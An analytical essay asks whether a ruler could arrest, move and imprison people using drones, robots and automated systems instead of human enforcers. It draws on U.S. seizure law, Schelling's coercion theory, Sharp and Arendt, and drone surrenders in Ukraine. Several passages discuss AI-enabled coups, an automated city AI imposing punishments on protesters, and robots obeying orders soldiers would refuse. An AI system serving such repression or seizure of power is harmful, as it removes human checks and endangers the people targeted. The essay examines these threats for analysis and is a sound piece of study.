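# Arrest, Transport and Imprisonment without Human Enforcers

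## What it takes to seize and hold a person

Custody means keeping a person in a place they are not free to leave, from arrest to release. People do most of this work everywhere in the world. Police officers make the arrests, escorts move the prisoners and guards run the jails. Governments own a growing number of remote systems, meaning machines that act at a distance, such as aerial drones, tracked ground robots, camera networks and doors that an operator can lock from another building. These machines already do much of the watching and some of the killing, but very little of the arresting. A drone can find a man in a field and kill him, but it cannot put him in a cell because it has no way to take hold of his arm or remove a knife from his boot.

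That gap is the usual reason for thinking that every government will need human enforcers (the police officers, soldiers and guards who carry out its orders in person) until somebody builds general-purpose robots that can do most physical tasks a person can, including handling another person's body. Whether this reasoning holds depends a good deal on how much of the work of an arrest the arrested person does.

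Rulers would want to replace human enforcers because enforcers can refuse orders. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and a guard can leave a gate open or go over to the other side. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use artificial intelligence to take over a state, that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through a society. AI systems and robots loyal to one person would remove that check. But the study's scenario assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that fully replace soldiers, so it leaves open how far a ruler could get with much less capable technology.

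### Touch or submission

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids "unreasonable" seizures of the person, so American judges have had to work out exactly when one person has taken control of another.

In April 1988 a group of youths in Oakland, California, ran when they saw an unmarked police car. Officer Jerry Pertoso chased one of them, Hodari D., on foot. When Hodari saw that the officer was almost upon him, he threw away a small rock of crack cocaine, and a moment later Pertoso tackled and handcuffed him. If Hodari had already been seized when he threw the rock, the seizure was unlawful and the prosecution could not use the cocaine. In *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that he had not been. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that an arrest requires either physical force, for which the slightest touch is enough, or submission to a show of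 authority. An officer who shouts "Stop, in the name of the law!" at someone who keeps running has not seized that person. Scalia cited an earlier case in which police cars with flashing lights chased a driver for 20 miles. The lights were a show of authority, but the driver did not stop until he crashed, fatally, into a police roadblock.

Justice Stevens objected in dissent that, under this definition, the Fourth Amendment would not apply if an officer shot at an innocent citizen and missed.

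In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to three that police officers had seized a woman by shooting her, even though she got away. In 2014 two New Mexico police officers fired 13 shots at Roxanne Torres as she drove away from them in Albuquerque. She said she thought they were carjackers, and the Court took her account as the basis for the appeal. Two bullets hit her in the back and temporarily paralysed her left arm. She drove on, stole another car and travelled 75 miles to a hospital, which had her flown back to Albuquerque, where the police arrested her the next day. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that force applied to the body with intent to restrain is a seizure even when the person gets away, and that a bullet can touch a person as readily as the end of a finger can.

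Under American law, then, a person can be seized from a distance, presumably even by a drone, but that alone does not put them in a cell. Roberts wrote that a seizure by force lasts only as long as the force does, unless the suspect submits. He distinguished it from seizure by *control*, which requires either submission or an end to the person's freedom of movement. Torres was under nobody's control in the hours after the shooting. Custody requires control, so from here on "seizure" means taking control of a person, either by physical force or by their submission to an order. It also matters that Torres mistook the officers for carjackers, because nobody can submit to an order without recognising it as one. A machine overhead may leave a person less sure who is giving the order than an officer in a marked vest would.

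### Taking and compelling

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the same distinction in his theory of war. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), he separated taking something by brute force from coercing the other side into handing it over. Brute force requires only that its target be weak enough, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but it can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A threat of pain can in principle make a victim do anything they are able to do.

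His example is an arrest. A fighter can disable a man with stunning or bone-breaking blows, but to take him to jail the fighter has to exploit the man's own efforts. "Come-along" holds do this by threatening pain and giving relief as long as the man complies, so that he walks there himself.

An armed drone is better at threatening people than at seizing them by force. Its force mainly wounds or kills, which rarely delivers a usable prisoner. But it can make a remote threat, which is a threat of harm that machines deliver and carry out with no human enforcer near the target. This is cruder than the come-along hold, in which the pain rises and falls with every step, but it is harder to counter with a threat in return. Schelling remarked that drivers make others give way by threatening a collision, and that this cannot work against an unmanned vehicle. In the same way, a person can threaten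 a lone policeman back, but can at most destroy a drone.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from *compellence*, a term he coined for a threat meant to make someone act. "Stay in the house or we shoot" deters, while "come out and walk to the checkpoint" compels. A deterrer can announce the line and wait, ideally forever. A compeller has to set a deadline, which is hard to get right because it must leave enough time to comply but not so much that people can ignore it. He also has to make clear where they should go, what they should do there and when he will be satisfied. All else equal, then, a remote threat should be better at keeping people in place than at collecting them, and taking them into custody requires someone to collect them.

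### Assurance

Neither kind of threat works without an assurance, a believable promise that a person who complies will not be harmed anyway. Schelling observed that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." If death seems certain whether or not the victim complies, the threat may stun him, but it gives him no reason to comply.

A deterrent assurance becomes more credible with time, because a man who stays back and is not shot has some evidence by evening that the promise is being kept. A compellent assurance is harder to demonstrate in advance without a long record of kept promises. This is why, as Schelling noted, governments that want rebels to surrender often have to make offers of amnesty or safe passage credible first.

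For decades, political scientists neglected the promise not to punish a target that complies. In the usual model of coercion, the coercer decides whether to punish a target that defies, and a target that concedes is left in peace. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of how states respond to threats over their nuclear programmes, adds a decision to this model: after a concession, the coercer again chooses whether to punish. Targets anticipate that they could be punished even if they concede, and may defy for that reason.

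He gives several reasons why a state might expect punishment after giving in, and all of them have counterparts at a police station. A target may face many demands at once, as when someone reports to the police over unpaid tax and is also questioned about a demonstration. There may be several coercers, only one of whom has promised anything, as when a militia can get at people whom the police have agreed to release. Concessions may also reveal things the coercer did not know, as answers can in an interrogation. An arrested person is worse placed than most governments in one respect, because by submitting they give up the ability to run, which was much of their bargaining power.

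In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a coercer's threats more believable but makes its promises not to hurt those who comply less believable, since little restrains a powerful coercer from breaking them. They tested this by presenting a nationally representative sample of Americans with an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its past record of restraint. More power raised belief in the threats and lowered belief in the assurances, while a reputation for restraint raised belief in the assurances.

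A survey about an imagined dispute between states is weak evidence about how a person would respond to an armed drone, and so are Pauly's figures on how often American threats have succeeded (18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on who is counting). Individuals would probably give in more often than states do, because a government can survive a bombing campaign but a person who refuses can be shot dead. The reasoning about assurance does apply to individuals, and it poses a problem for a ruler without human enforcers. The surveillance and weapons that make refusal look hopeless also give the person reason to believe that, once he is in custody, nobody will be able to enforce the ruler's promises.

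### The steps of custody

Arresting and holding a person takes a series of tasks, and a compliant person does a surprising share of them for the captor.

| Step | The job | What a compliant person does | Does that finish the job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Learn where the person is | Reports to a named place | Yes |
| Stop | End their free movement | Stands still | Yes |
| Search and disarm | Remove weapons, tools and phones | Empties pockets, puts things down | Partly: somebody has to check |
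| Restrain | Limit what they can do with hands and feet | Puts on handcuffs | Partly: somebody has to check |
| Move | Get them to the place of detention | Walks, or boards a vehicle | Yes |
| Admit | Identify them and put them in a cell | Gives a name, walks in | Mostly |
| Keep | Prevent them from leaving, perhaps for years | Stays | Only while they go on choosing to |
| Feed and treat | Keep them alive | Eats, reports an illness | Partly: the sick need care |
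| Produce | Bring them out for questioning or trial | Walks out, answers | Yes |

A prisoner can do nearly every step of an arrest himself, up to the cell door, which is why one officer can bring in one man. Some soldiers in Ukraine have gone through the early steps with only a drone in front of them.

Unlike the other early steps of an arrest, a search cannot rely on apparent compliance, because the person most likely to hide a knife is the one pretending to comply. People who put on their own handcuffs may also only pretend to fasten them. Officers check for both by hand, which is more reliable than checking with a camera.

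Nonviolent refusal can also break the sequence. Someone who sits down blocks the "move" step, and it commonly takes several police officers to carry off one limp protester. A ruler without enforcers then has to wound or kill the person, give up, or find someone else to carry them. This could be a coerced helper, a person forced by threat to seize, move or guard others for a regime they do not support.

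Compellence, the use of threats to make someone act, can be enough to get a person into a cell, but the walls that keep him there are brute force in Schelling's sense and work whatever he wants or believes. A ruler who could get people into cells by threats alone would no longer need their agreement to hold them, at least until a prisoner fell ill or tried to break the lock. It is harder to say how long a building could hold prisoners without guards.

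### What custody is for

A ruler needs a reason to go to the trouble of seizing and holding people, particularly if he could kill them instead. Schelling noted that jail can be forcible restraint or threatened privation, and that the two have opposite measures of success. A jailer succeeds at incapacitation, keeping people out of action, by locking up many people, but succeeds at deterrence when he has to lock up few.

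Killing, like custody, puts a person out of action and frightens others. Drones can already kill, so they can supply a substitute for custody for these two purposes. There are precedents for killing people instead of confining them. Schelling described the killing of American Indians as unilateral force, used partly because the authorities had despaired of making them behave and "could not confine them".

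The remaining purposes, most clearly interrogation, require the person to be alive. Schelling cited the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive says nothing, and the mate laughs because everyone present knows that a man with a cut throat can't tell them. A ruler who uses a drone to demand that a wanted organiser come in for questioning is in a similar position. The more the ruler wants her information, the less believable the threat to kill her becomes.

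Forced labour also needs a live captive, and so does hostage-taking, which Schelling called the power to hurt in its purest form. In his example from the age of air power, the British bombed Arab villages after warning the inhabitants so that they could leave. The British then demanded hostages from the tribes as one of their terms, partly, it seems, because holding them would make the settlement easier to enforce without more bombing.

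Finally, a ruler may want to remove someone without making a martyr. A public killing gives a movement a funeral to gather at and a date to commemorate. If the ruler imprisons the person instead, the public may forget them, and the ruler can still release or trade them later.

### A rule for compliance

The considerations so far fit into one line. Suppose that a ruler orders a person to report to a detention site. The person reports if

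*pH* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *qH*

where *p* is the chance that the ruler punishes refusal, *H* is the harm that this punishment would do, *C* is the harm that the person expects from custody itself, and *q* is the chance of suffering *H* despite complying. The left side is the expected cost of refusing and the right side the expected cost of reporting. It is the same weighing that Cebul and colleagues attribute to states, punishment for defiance against punishment despite compliance, with the unpleasantness of the cell added. Set *H* at 100:

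| *p* | *q* | *C* | Cost of refusing | Cost of reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 90 | 27 + 10 = 37 | Reports |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 95 | 90 | 85.5 + 10 = 95.5 | Refuses |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 30 | 40 | 21 + 30 = 51 | Refuses |

In the middle row, the threat and the promise are as good as in the top row, but the person refuses because custody looks almost as bad as the punishment. In the bottom row, custody is tolerable, but the threat is weak and the promise is doubtful.

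This formula is only an illustration. Nobody has estimated its quantities for real people, who don't know *p* and *q*, may panic, and may care more about their families or their honour than about anything in the formula. It is still useful for seeing how each quantity affects the decision. Rearranged, it implies that the person reports only if *C* is less than *H*(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If compliance looks as dangerous as defiance, so that *q* equals *p*, nobody reports, however comfortable the cell. If punishment for refusal is certain, so that *p* is 1, the promise hardly matters, and anyone who fears custody less than the punishment will take the chance and report. The promise matters most between these two cases, when the person thinks they might get away.

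It also quantifies the trouble with strength. A ruler with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1 can bring in anyone whose *C* is below about 33. Suppose he buys more drones and *p* rises to 0.6. If the purchase also convinces people that he will do as he likes with them afterwards, and *q* rises to 0.4, the cut-off stays at about 33, so he can bring in no one he couldn't before.

*C* varies from person to person far more than the ruler's equipment does. People have little reason to run if they expect a night in a cell and a fine, but a lot of reason if they expect torture or life in prison, as the people a ruler most wants to hold often will.

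## Four views on whether custody is a real obstacle

The usual argument that a government needs human enforcers until general-purpose robots arrive assumes that taking people into custody requires hands, and that a ruler cannot control people without being able to take them into custody. Either assumption could be false on its own. A ruler might manage custody with machines he can buy today, or he might control people well enough without locking them up. A more sceptical view is that ruling requires a kind of cooperation that no machine can extract, so neither custody nor other coercion by machines would be enough.

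The four views differ on when a regime could replace its enforcers, as well as how. It could start now if today's machines are enough, or if a ruler doesn't need custody. If custody requires physically handling people, the regime has to wait for robots that can carry a struggling man down a staircase. If rule requires cooperation, even those robots won't be enough.

### Custody needs hands

The argument that custody requires physically handling people starts with those who refuse to report. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 people to report and 950 do. The other 50 will include many of the organisers the ruler was after, since they have the most to fear from custody. Somebody has to pull them out of attics or lift them off the road. The 950 will also hear what happened, and if lying down in the road defeats the machine, fewer of them will report next time.

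In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to this position. He counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two citizens, but writes that the technical system has "lacked limbs", which he calls a major vulnerability. The Communist Party can use cameras and phones to learn who visited an internet café and for how long, but police officers still inspect the café's records and check in person on Tibetans, Uyghurs and dissidents. Weber draws on the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits the suppression of dissent in China more to millions of informers and spies than to cameras or artificial intelligence. Weber agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door.

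The Chinese Communist Party is trying to supply robot enforcers. In March 2025 the police in Hangzhou's Binjiang district introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, which works alongside aerial drones, two- and four-legged robots and driverless cars. When Weber wrote, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, but could not arrest anyone. He expects robots to start arresting dissidents directly but gives no date.

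Weber does not say that coercion has to wait for robots with hands, and he describes other machines that could do a good deal before then. The strict version of this view, that a government needs human enforcers until it has such robots, is therefore a reconstruction. Davidson and colleagues worry about robots replacing soldiers who refuse to fire, and say little about how to move prisoners who won't walk. A robot that could do everything a soldier does would solve both problems for the ruler.

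In April 2025, they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They also cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. They added that robots able to match people at every task still need significant technical progress.

On this view, the first robot arrest would matter less than the point at which a government owns enough such robots to police a city. Robots also need time for recharging and repair, so a force that patrols around the clock needs spares. But "general-purpose" may be the wrong threshold, because a machine that can carry limp protesters to a van could be built before one that can do most jobs. On the other hand, a person who is fighting back may be one of the hardest things for a robot to handle, since he moves unpredictably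 and the ruler wants him alive. Arrest could then be one of the last physical jobs that robots learn.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a ruler must be able to catch everyone. Human police forces don't catch everyone, and governments survive with fugitives at large. A ruler without human enforcers would only have to do about as well as a mediocre police force.

### Today's machines are enough

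The opposing view is that a ruler can already carry out an arrest by combining existing means. The target walks into custody, the building keeps him there, and people acting under threat do the rest. This full version of the argument is a reconstruction, but parts of it have been published.

Weber supplies one. He imagines a dissident who gets into her self-driving car and finds that the doors have been locked remotely and she cannot open them. The car then drives her to a police station. He says autonomous cars will soon be able to do this, and he calls it the party's dream. Unlike an aerial drone, the car could move a living person against her will. But she could avoid it by walking, and police officers at the station would still have to search her and put her in a cell.

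Coerced helpers could fill some of these gaps. In the earlier example, a man who rated custody at 95 refused to report despite a strong threat. Suppose the ruler now orders the man's neighbour, under the same threat, to bring him in. The neighbour doesn't face a cell himself. If he rates the shame and danger of the job at 40, the rule for compliance puts the harm to him at 36 + 10 = 46 if he helps and 90 if he refuses, so he helps. A threat that fails against a wanted man can therefore succeed against the people around him, because they lose less by obeying. This is probably the best argument that a ruler does not need new machines.

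The neighbour is not a reliable policeman, however. He may warn the man, tie a loose knot or report that nobody was at home. The ruler can watch him or send someone else to check, but then somebody has to watch the checker, and each layer works only if people believe that obeying will keep them safe. The neighbour still appeals to a ruler who fears his own army, because he has no weapon, barracks or comrades to mutiny with.

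In a milder version of this view, a ruler keeps a few human enforcers instead of none. A reader described it in a comment on a 2016 post by the researcher Heather Roff for Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics. The reader imagines riot-control robots that still need a lot of remote supervision. The operators could be fewer than the police they replaced, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. They could also work from a small number of buildings, where "a few armed loyalists could manage many unarmed remote operators". Since no officer would be in danger, the robots could use less force and leave a protest movement with fewer martyrs. The ruler would still depend on human enforcers, but on so few that he could choose them carefully and pay them well.

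Some coups have needed few people. Davidson and colleagues mention 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But coups this small work only when the rest of the armed forces stand aside, which they may do out of confusion, inertia or fear of bloodshed. These are also only the numbers needed to take over a government, which usually brings control of its police. Policing the population without that force would be a much larger job.

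If today's machines are enough to arrest, transport and imprison people, why do governments still employ police officers? The method may work badly, or a government with an obedient police force may have no reason to try anything so crude. If the second explanation is right, the best place to look for trials is where an armed force has drones overhead and cannot safely send its own people forward.

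### Doing without custody

The third possibility is that a ruler with enough information could punish nearly every offence without locking anyone up, by imposing penalties on people where they are ("punishment in place"). Governments already punish most minor offences this way, for example by fining drivers for speeding.

In Weber's hypothetical example, a police officer instructs a city's central AI system to make sure that a protest does not recur. The system identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days and keeps their cars within set limits. It sends private messages to their friends and relatives, marking the protesters as people to avoid. It assigns each protester a few hours of community service a week and an hour a day by phone or computer with a "recovery" agent, which mixes interrogation with political instruction. People who refuse or make no progress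 face longer or harsher penalties, and human officials step in only in unusual cases.

The scenario is hypothetical, but some of the systems it would need already exist. Weber reports that in March 2025 the Chinese company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities to use it. Humans there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber adds that an AI agent could block someone from buying transport with WeChat Pay but still let them buy food.

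The phone sessions partly answer the objection that a ruler needs custody for interrogation. But a person at home can think over a reply or agree a story with friends beforehand, which isolation in a cell is meant to prevent.

In harsher versions of this view, machines kill people instead of fining them. Roff's post starts from the theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, that leaders stay in power by keeping a "winning coalition" of supporters satisfied. She argues that a leader with autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements and recognise their faces, would no longer have to buy that support and could intimidate the coalition as well. Her argument does not depend on arrests. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that states may find it relatively cheap "to identify and destroy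 dissenters". One of the scenarios in Davidson and colleagues involves no imprisonment and ends with tiny drones "neutralising" military and government officials while thousands more patrol the capital.

None of these writers claims that a ruler could do without prisons, and Weber expects machines to make arrests. The claim that a ruler could do without custody is inferred from what they say about punishment.

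Penalties such as travel bans and home confinement let a ruler skip the hardest steps of custody, since nobody has to search a prisoner, carry him or feed him for ten years. The difficulty is people who ignore the milder penalties. A ban on train travel hurts a commuter but means little to someone who doesn't travel. The ruler can add penalties up to home confinement, but if a person leaves home anyway, the ruler has to injure or kill him, find someone to seize him, or let him go. If the ruler kills people for small acts of defiance, others may conclude that obeying won't protect them for long either.

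Robotics hardly affects the timing here. Exclusion from services works wherever people depend on payment, transport and identity systems that the ruler controls, and China is further along than most countries. Its reach is still uneven. Weber notes that information from Tibet passes through layers of bureaucrats before it reaches Beijing, while Hebei, the province bordering Beijing, shares an AI system with the capital. Killing needs only weapons that armies already have and the ability to find the right person.

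### Rule needs cooperation

The best-known source for the sceptical position is the political scientist Gene Sharp's work on nonviolent resistance. Sharp held that no ruler has any power of his own. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who obey and assist, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions. Other people supply all six and can withdraw them. The more detailed the control a ruler wants, the more help he needs. Even sanctions depend on other people, because police and soldiers have to carry them out and the people who face them have to be afraid enough to give in. Sharp therefore rejects the theory that power derives from violence.

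Machines weaken part of this argument. They can carry out sanctions without police, and they can replace some of the people and skills that a ruler would otherwise have to recruit. But they don't give him authority, and somebody still has to grow the food and run the power stations. They also work mainly through fear. According to *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Sharp thought that people also obey out of habit, moral obligation and self-interest. A ruler who has only fear must keep threatening people who would once have obeyed out of habit.

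Sharp also conceded that rulers can deal with their subjects "one by one" if the ruling minority is united and the majority has no independent organisations. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* he argues that a ruler is hardest to control when the population is a mass of "atomized individuals" without unions, churches, parties or other groups that let them act together. Remote systems are well suited to dealing with people one by one, and the messages in Weber's scenario that tell a protester's friends to avoid her would help to atomise the population. Sharp's theory implies that remote threats should fail against a well-organised society, but it gives much less reason to expect this where the ruler has already broken up the society's organisations.

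The political theorist Hannah Arendt agreed with Sharp about every government that had existed so far. She distinguished power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which relies on instruments. In *On Violence* (1970) she wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

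Her exception concerns destroying people, so it supports the idea that a ruler can do without custody more than the idea that machines can arrest anyone. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, Roger Berkowitz considers the objection that people still have to build, program and maintain drones. He replies that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can. The ruler would still depend on other people's cooperation, but those people would seldom see what their work was for.

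Arendt's exception has been slow to arrive. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, she repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would displace human ones "within a very few years".

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that democracy spread partly because gunpowder made ordinary men with guns militarily important, so states needed their support. Mass-produced smart weapons could end that, because a state's ability to make them might no longer depend on its popularity, and robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. One commenter objects that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate, not winning battles, and that without this legitimacy an occupier can draw almost no power from a modern economy. The commenter says the only method that currently works is dense occupation with riflemen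 and police, and that robots are no better at winning people over.

Someone defending the post replies that rulers will need legitimacy less as people become less necessary to the economy, and will instead need robots that can secure mines and other resources for making more robots. The objector answers that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or displace everyone nearby. Another commenter says that this willingness is probably the crux, and someone else says that much depends on how many humans manufacturing still requires.

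The defence is stronger than it may look, because automating the mine changes the kind of threat the ruler has to make. If he needs miners, he has to make them turn up every morning and dig well, which is the most demanding kind of compellence. If machines do the digging, he only has to keep people away, and remote threats are much better suited to that. As the objector would point out, insurgents could still attack roads, power lines and pipes, and a ruler can't fence off a whole economy. But he would no longer need the population to do much except stay away.

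Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that strikes might have no effect if AI systems could do the strikers' work. They also compare governments funded by taxes from AI companies to governments funded by oil, which have less reason to answer to their citizens. Roff thinks that a regime ruling by automated terror is more likely to survive if it has free resources or foreign aid. So a ruler with enough oil might not have to wait for an automated economy.

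Weber is closest to the sceptics, even though he expects robots to arrest people. He argues that if the party fails to deliver prosperity, no number of machines will contain the unrest. One of his examples is the night rides from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, which became a student craze in 2024. The authorities monitored the rides for weeks but were still surprised by their popularity, and they abruptly shut them down in early November after tens of thousands of cyclists had clogged the highway. He also cites the November 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns, in which thousands of people took to the streets in several cities.

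These cases show that surveillance doesn't prevent surprises, but it may still help keep a government in power. The party survived both, and Weber himself cites research finding that regimes which rely on digital repression last longer than those that don't. His more interesting argument is that automation could deprive the party of an excuse. Chinese security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints deflect anger from the leadership. If Beijing can see everything directly, citizens may ask why it does nothing about their grievances.

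On this view, a ruler can govern without human enforcers only after becoming able to do without the population's work, or willing to kill on a very large scale. Having robots that can make arrests is not enough. The strictest sceptics think rulers will never be able to govern this way, because people will always find some way to make a country ungovernable.

### Questions that would settle it

Much of this disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

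1. **Do soldiers surrender to machines?** If people under fire won't give themselves up to a drone, the case for today's machines fails at the outset. If they will, it at least gets past the first steps of an arrest.
2. **Do civilians report when someone orders them to from a distance?** They usually have more time to think than soldiers do, and more places to hide. A ruler who can move people only while a weapon is pointing at them needs a great many weapons.
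3. **What can machines do when a person refuses?** The case for hands depends on how many people refuse, whether machines can handle them without killing them, and whether coerced helpers can do the rest.
4. **Can a building hold prisoners without guards?** A ruler who can collect people but not keep them has gained little, and even today's machines would then need human jailers.
5. **Can punishment in place do the work of capture?** If it can, the answers about arrest and prisons matter much less, because a ruler could leave most people at home.
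6. **Can rule by remote threat last?** A method might work for a month and fail over ten years, as people learn its limits, organise, or stop believing that obedience will protect them.

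## Do soldiers surrender to machines?

Some do, and they did so before anyone had planned for it. During the Gulf War of 1991, the US Navy flew a small drone over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to see what a battleship's guns had hit. Several Iraqi soldiers signalled to the drone that they wanted to surrender, and coalition troops later landed and took them prisoner. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) describes the episode as a forerunner of surrenders to drones in Ukraine.

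Almost all the other evidence comes from that war. Drones have made it very dangerous for soldiers to go forward to collect prisoners near the front, so armies have a strong reason to get the prisoners to walk to them.

### Surrender by appointment

In 2022 Ukraine set up a procedure for surrendering to a drone. A Russian soldier who wants to surrender contacts a hotline run by the project "I Want to Live", and its operators take his details and send him coordinates. He goes there, waits until he sees a drone, and raises his hands. The Ukrainian pilot moves the drone up and down to accept the surrender, then flies it slowly ahead of him until he meets Ukrainian soldiers. If he loses sight of it, he has to wait for another one. Ukraine also flies drones with loudspeakers that invite Russian troops to surrender, remind them of their rights and promise them safe passage.

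The project's spokesman said in January 2023 that the hotline had been getting 200 to 300 calls a day since September, and that more than 4,000 requests to surrender had come in. Jasutis and colleagues call the scheme a great success, but they don't say how many men went beyond making a request and followed a drone.

A man who has called the hotline has already decided to surrender. The drone helps him cross to the other side without getting shot. So the scheme shows that a drone can escort a willing person on foot, but it provides little evidence about whether a drone can make an unwilling one come out.

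### Surrender under fire

The case that Ukrainian soldiers cite most proudly is closer to compellence. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had used only machines to capture prisoners and a treeline dugout in Kharkiv region that Ukrainian infantry had already failed to storm. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* gives the operators' account. The brigade hit the entrance with an FPV drone (a small drone that a pilot flies into its target by live video) and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines. As another robot drove up to finish the attack, the two surviving Russians held out a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender". A pilot then flew down a Mavic, a small commercial quadcopter, to show them where to go. They followed it and lay face down. Ukrainian infantry moved in afterwards and secured the treeline within 15 minutes.

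One of the operators said that "not a single shot was fired", though the operation used more than 20 kilograms of explosive. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told CNN that nobody had stormed a position and taken prisoners using only ground robots and drones before. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko describe his claim as hard to corroborate, but they report that the pilot was miles from the front line.

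The clearest film of men obeying an armed ground robot dates from January 2026, near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. It begins after an attack by unmanned systems. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) reports that three Russians came out of a damaged building one by one, hands raised, and approached a robot armed with a machine gun. Each man took off his gear and lay down beside it, according to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian*. DevDroid, the company that makes the robot, says the operator then guided the men until Ukrainian soldiers took them into custody (Khomenko, *Ukrainian Drones Force Four Russian Soldiers to Surrender Without a Single Shot*).

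Soldiers took over because the robot was armed with a machine gun and had no hands to restrain or search prisoners. Their next steps are fairly standard. Jasutis and colleagues say soldiers should restrain prisoners immediately, then search them for hidden weapons, equipment and useful documents. The US Marines teach a longer list: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard.

Surrender is the most dangerous moment for the captors. In Mosul in 2017, Islamic State fighters pretended to surrender so that they could carry out a mass suicide attack. The head of Sri Lanka's army said in 2001 that the Tamil Tigers mixed suicide bombers into surrendering groups, and that few of his soldiers would therefore risk taking a prisoner. A robot reduces this danger because it can make a man undress and lie down in the open before any human goes near him, and a bomber who tricks it destroys only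 a machine. A person still has to handcuff the prisoner and check his boots.

The Lyman robot was remotely operated, according to Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, although Euromaidan Press called it "autonomous". Its software can detect and track people. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the capture "likely the first recorded case" of troops surrendering to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. That need not contradict the brigade's claim about July 2025, since the two Russians in the dugout surrendered to a mixed force and walked behind a flying drone. DevDroid, which sells the robot, released the film.

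In March 2026, Russian paratroopers under attack obeyed a DJI Matrice quadcopter fitted with a loudspeaker. Its operators told them to raise their hands and follow it. Four men did so, and Ukrainian troops took them into custody when they arrived. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, relaying an article in *Forbes*, says that the journalist Andriy Tsaplienko published the video on 11 March. At least two other Ukrainian units each reported capturing four Russians that month. Drone pilots from the 47th Brigade used smoke to drive the men out of their shelter. Militarnyi's *Drone Forced Invaders to Lay Down Their Weapons Through Loudspeaker* describes the captures by a National Guard brigade on the Pokrovsk front. Anyone counting surrenders from videos could easily merge these groups or count one twice.

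The best-known claim, made by President Volodymyr Zelensky in April 2026, is also among the vaguest. He said that for the first time in the war unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position, that the occupiers had surrendered, and that no infantry had taken part, but he did not name the operation. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he may have meant a December 2025 assault north of Kharkiv, in which a National Guard brigade used 50 aerial drones and some ground robots. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who watched footage of that assault reported no surrenders, and a brigade spokesman told them that the soldiers who went in afterwards found corpses. Zelensky's description fits the July 2025 operation better, although infantry went in at the end.

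### What the videos leave out

On 7 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that more than 100 Russians had surrendered that winter thanks to drone units, whose pilots escort those who surrender to Ukrainian positions. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026) repeats his figure and adds that drones "eliminated" 88,898 Russian troops in the same period. If "eliminated" means killed, Ukrainian drones killed nearly 900 men for each one who surrendered to them.

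That ratio doesn't show how often soldiers refuse to surrender to machines, because most of the dead probably never got an offer. A strike drone has no loudspeaker, and its pilot may see a man for only a few seconds. Calculating a refusal rate would require the number of soldiers who heard an order from a machine and how many of them obeyed, hid, ran or fired back. Nobody has published these numbers. Units film their successes and have little reason to post a video of a loudspeaker drone addressing a seemingly empty trench for an hour.

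Reports of successful surrenders are not always reliable. The ministry's list of notable cases includes one from January 2026 in which a drone from the Rubizh Brigade found four Russians in a dugout, and they came out on orders from a loudspeaker. According to the ministry, Ukraine captured all four alive even though Russian forces tried to kill them. *Our drone took prisoners* (2026), published by the army's news agency, ArmyInform, appears to describe the same incident, but it reports that a Russian drone struck the men as they walked and only two survived.

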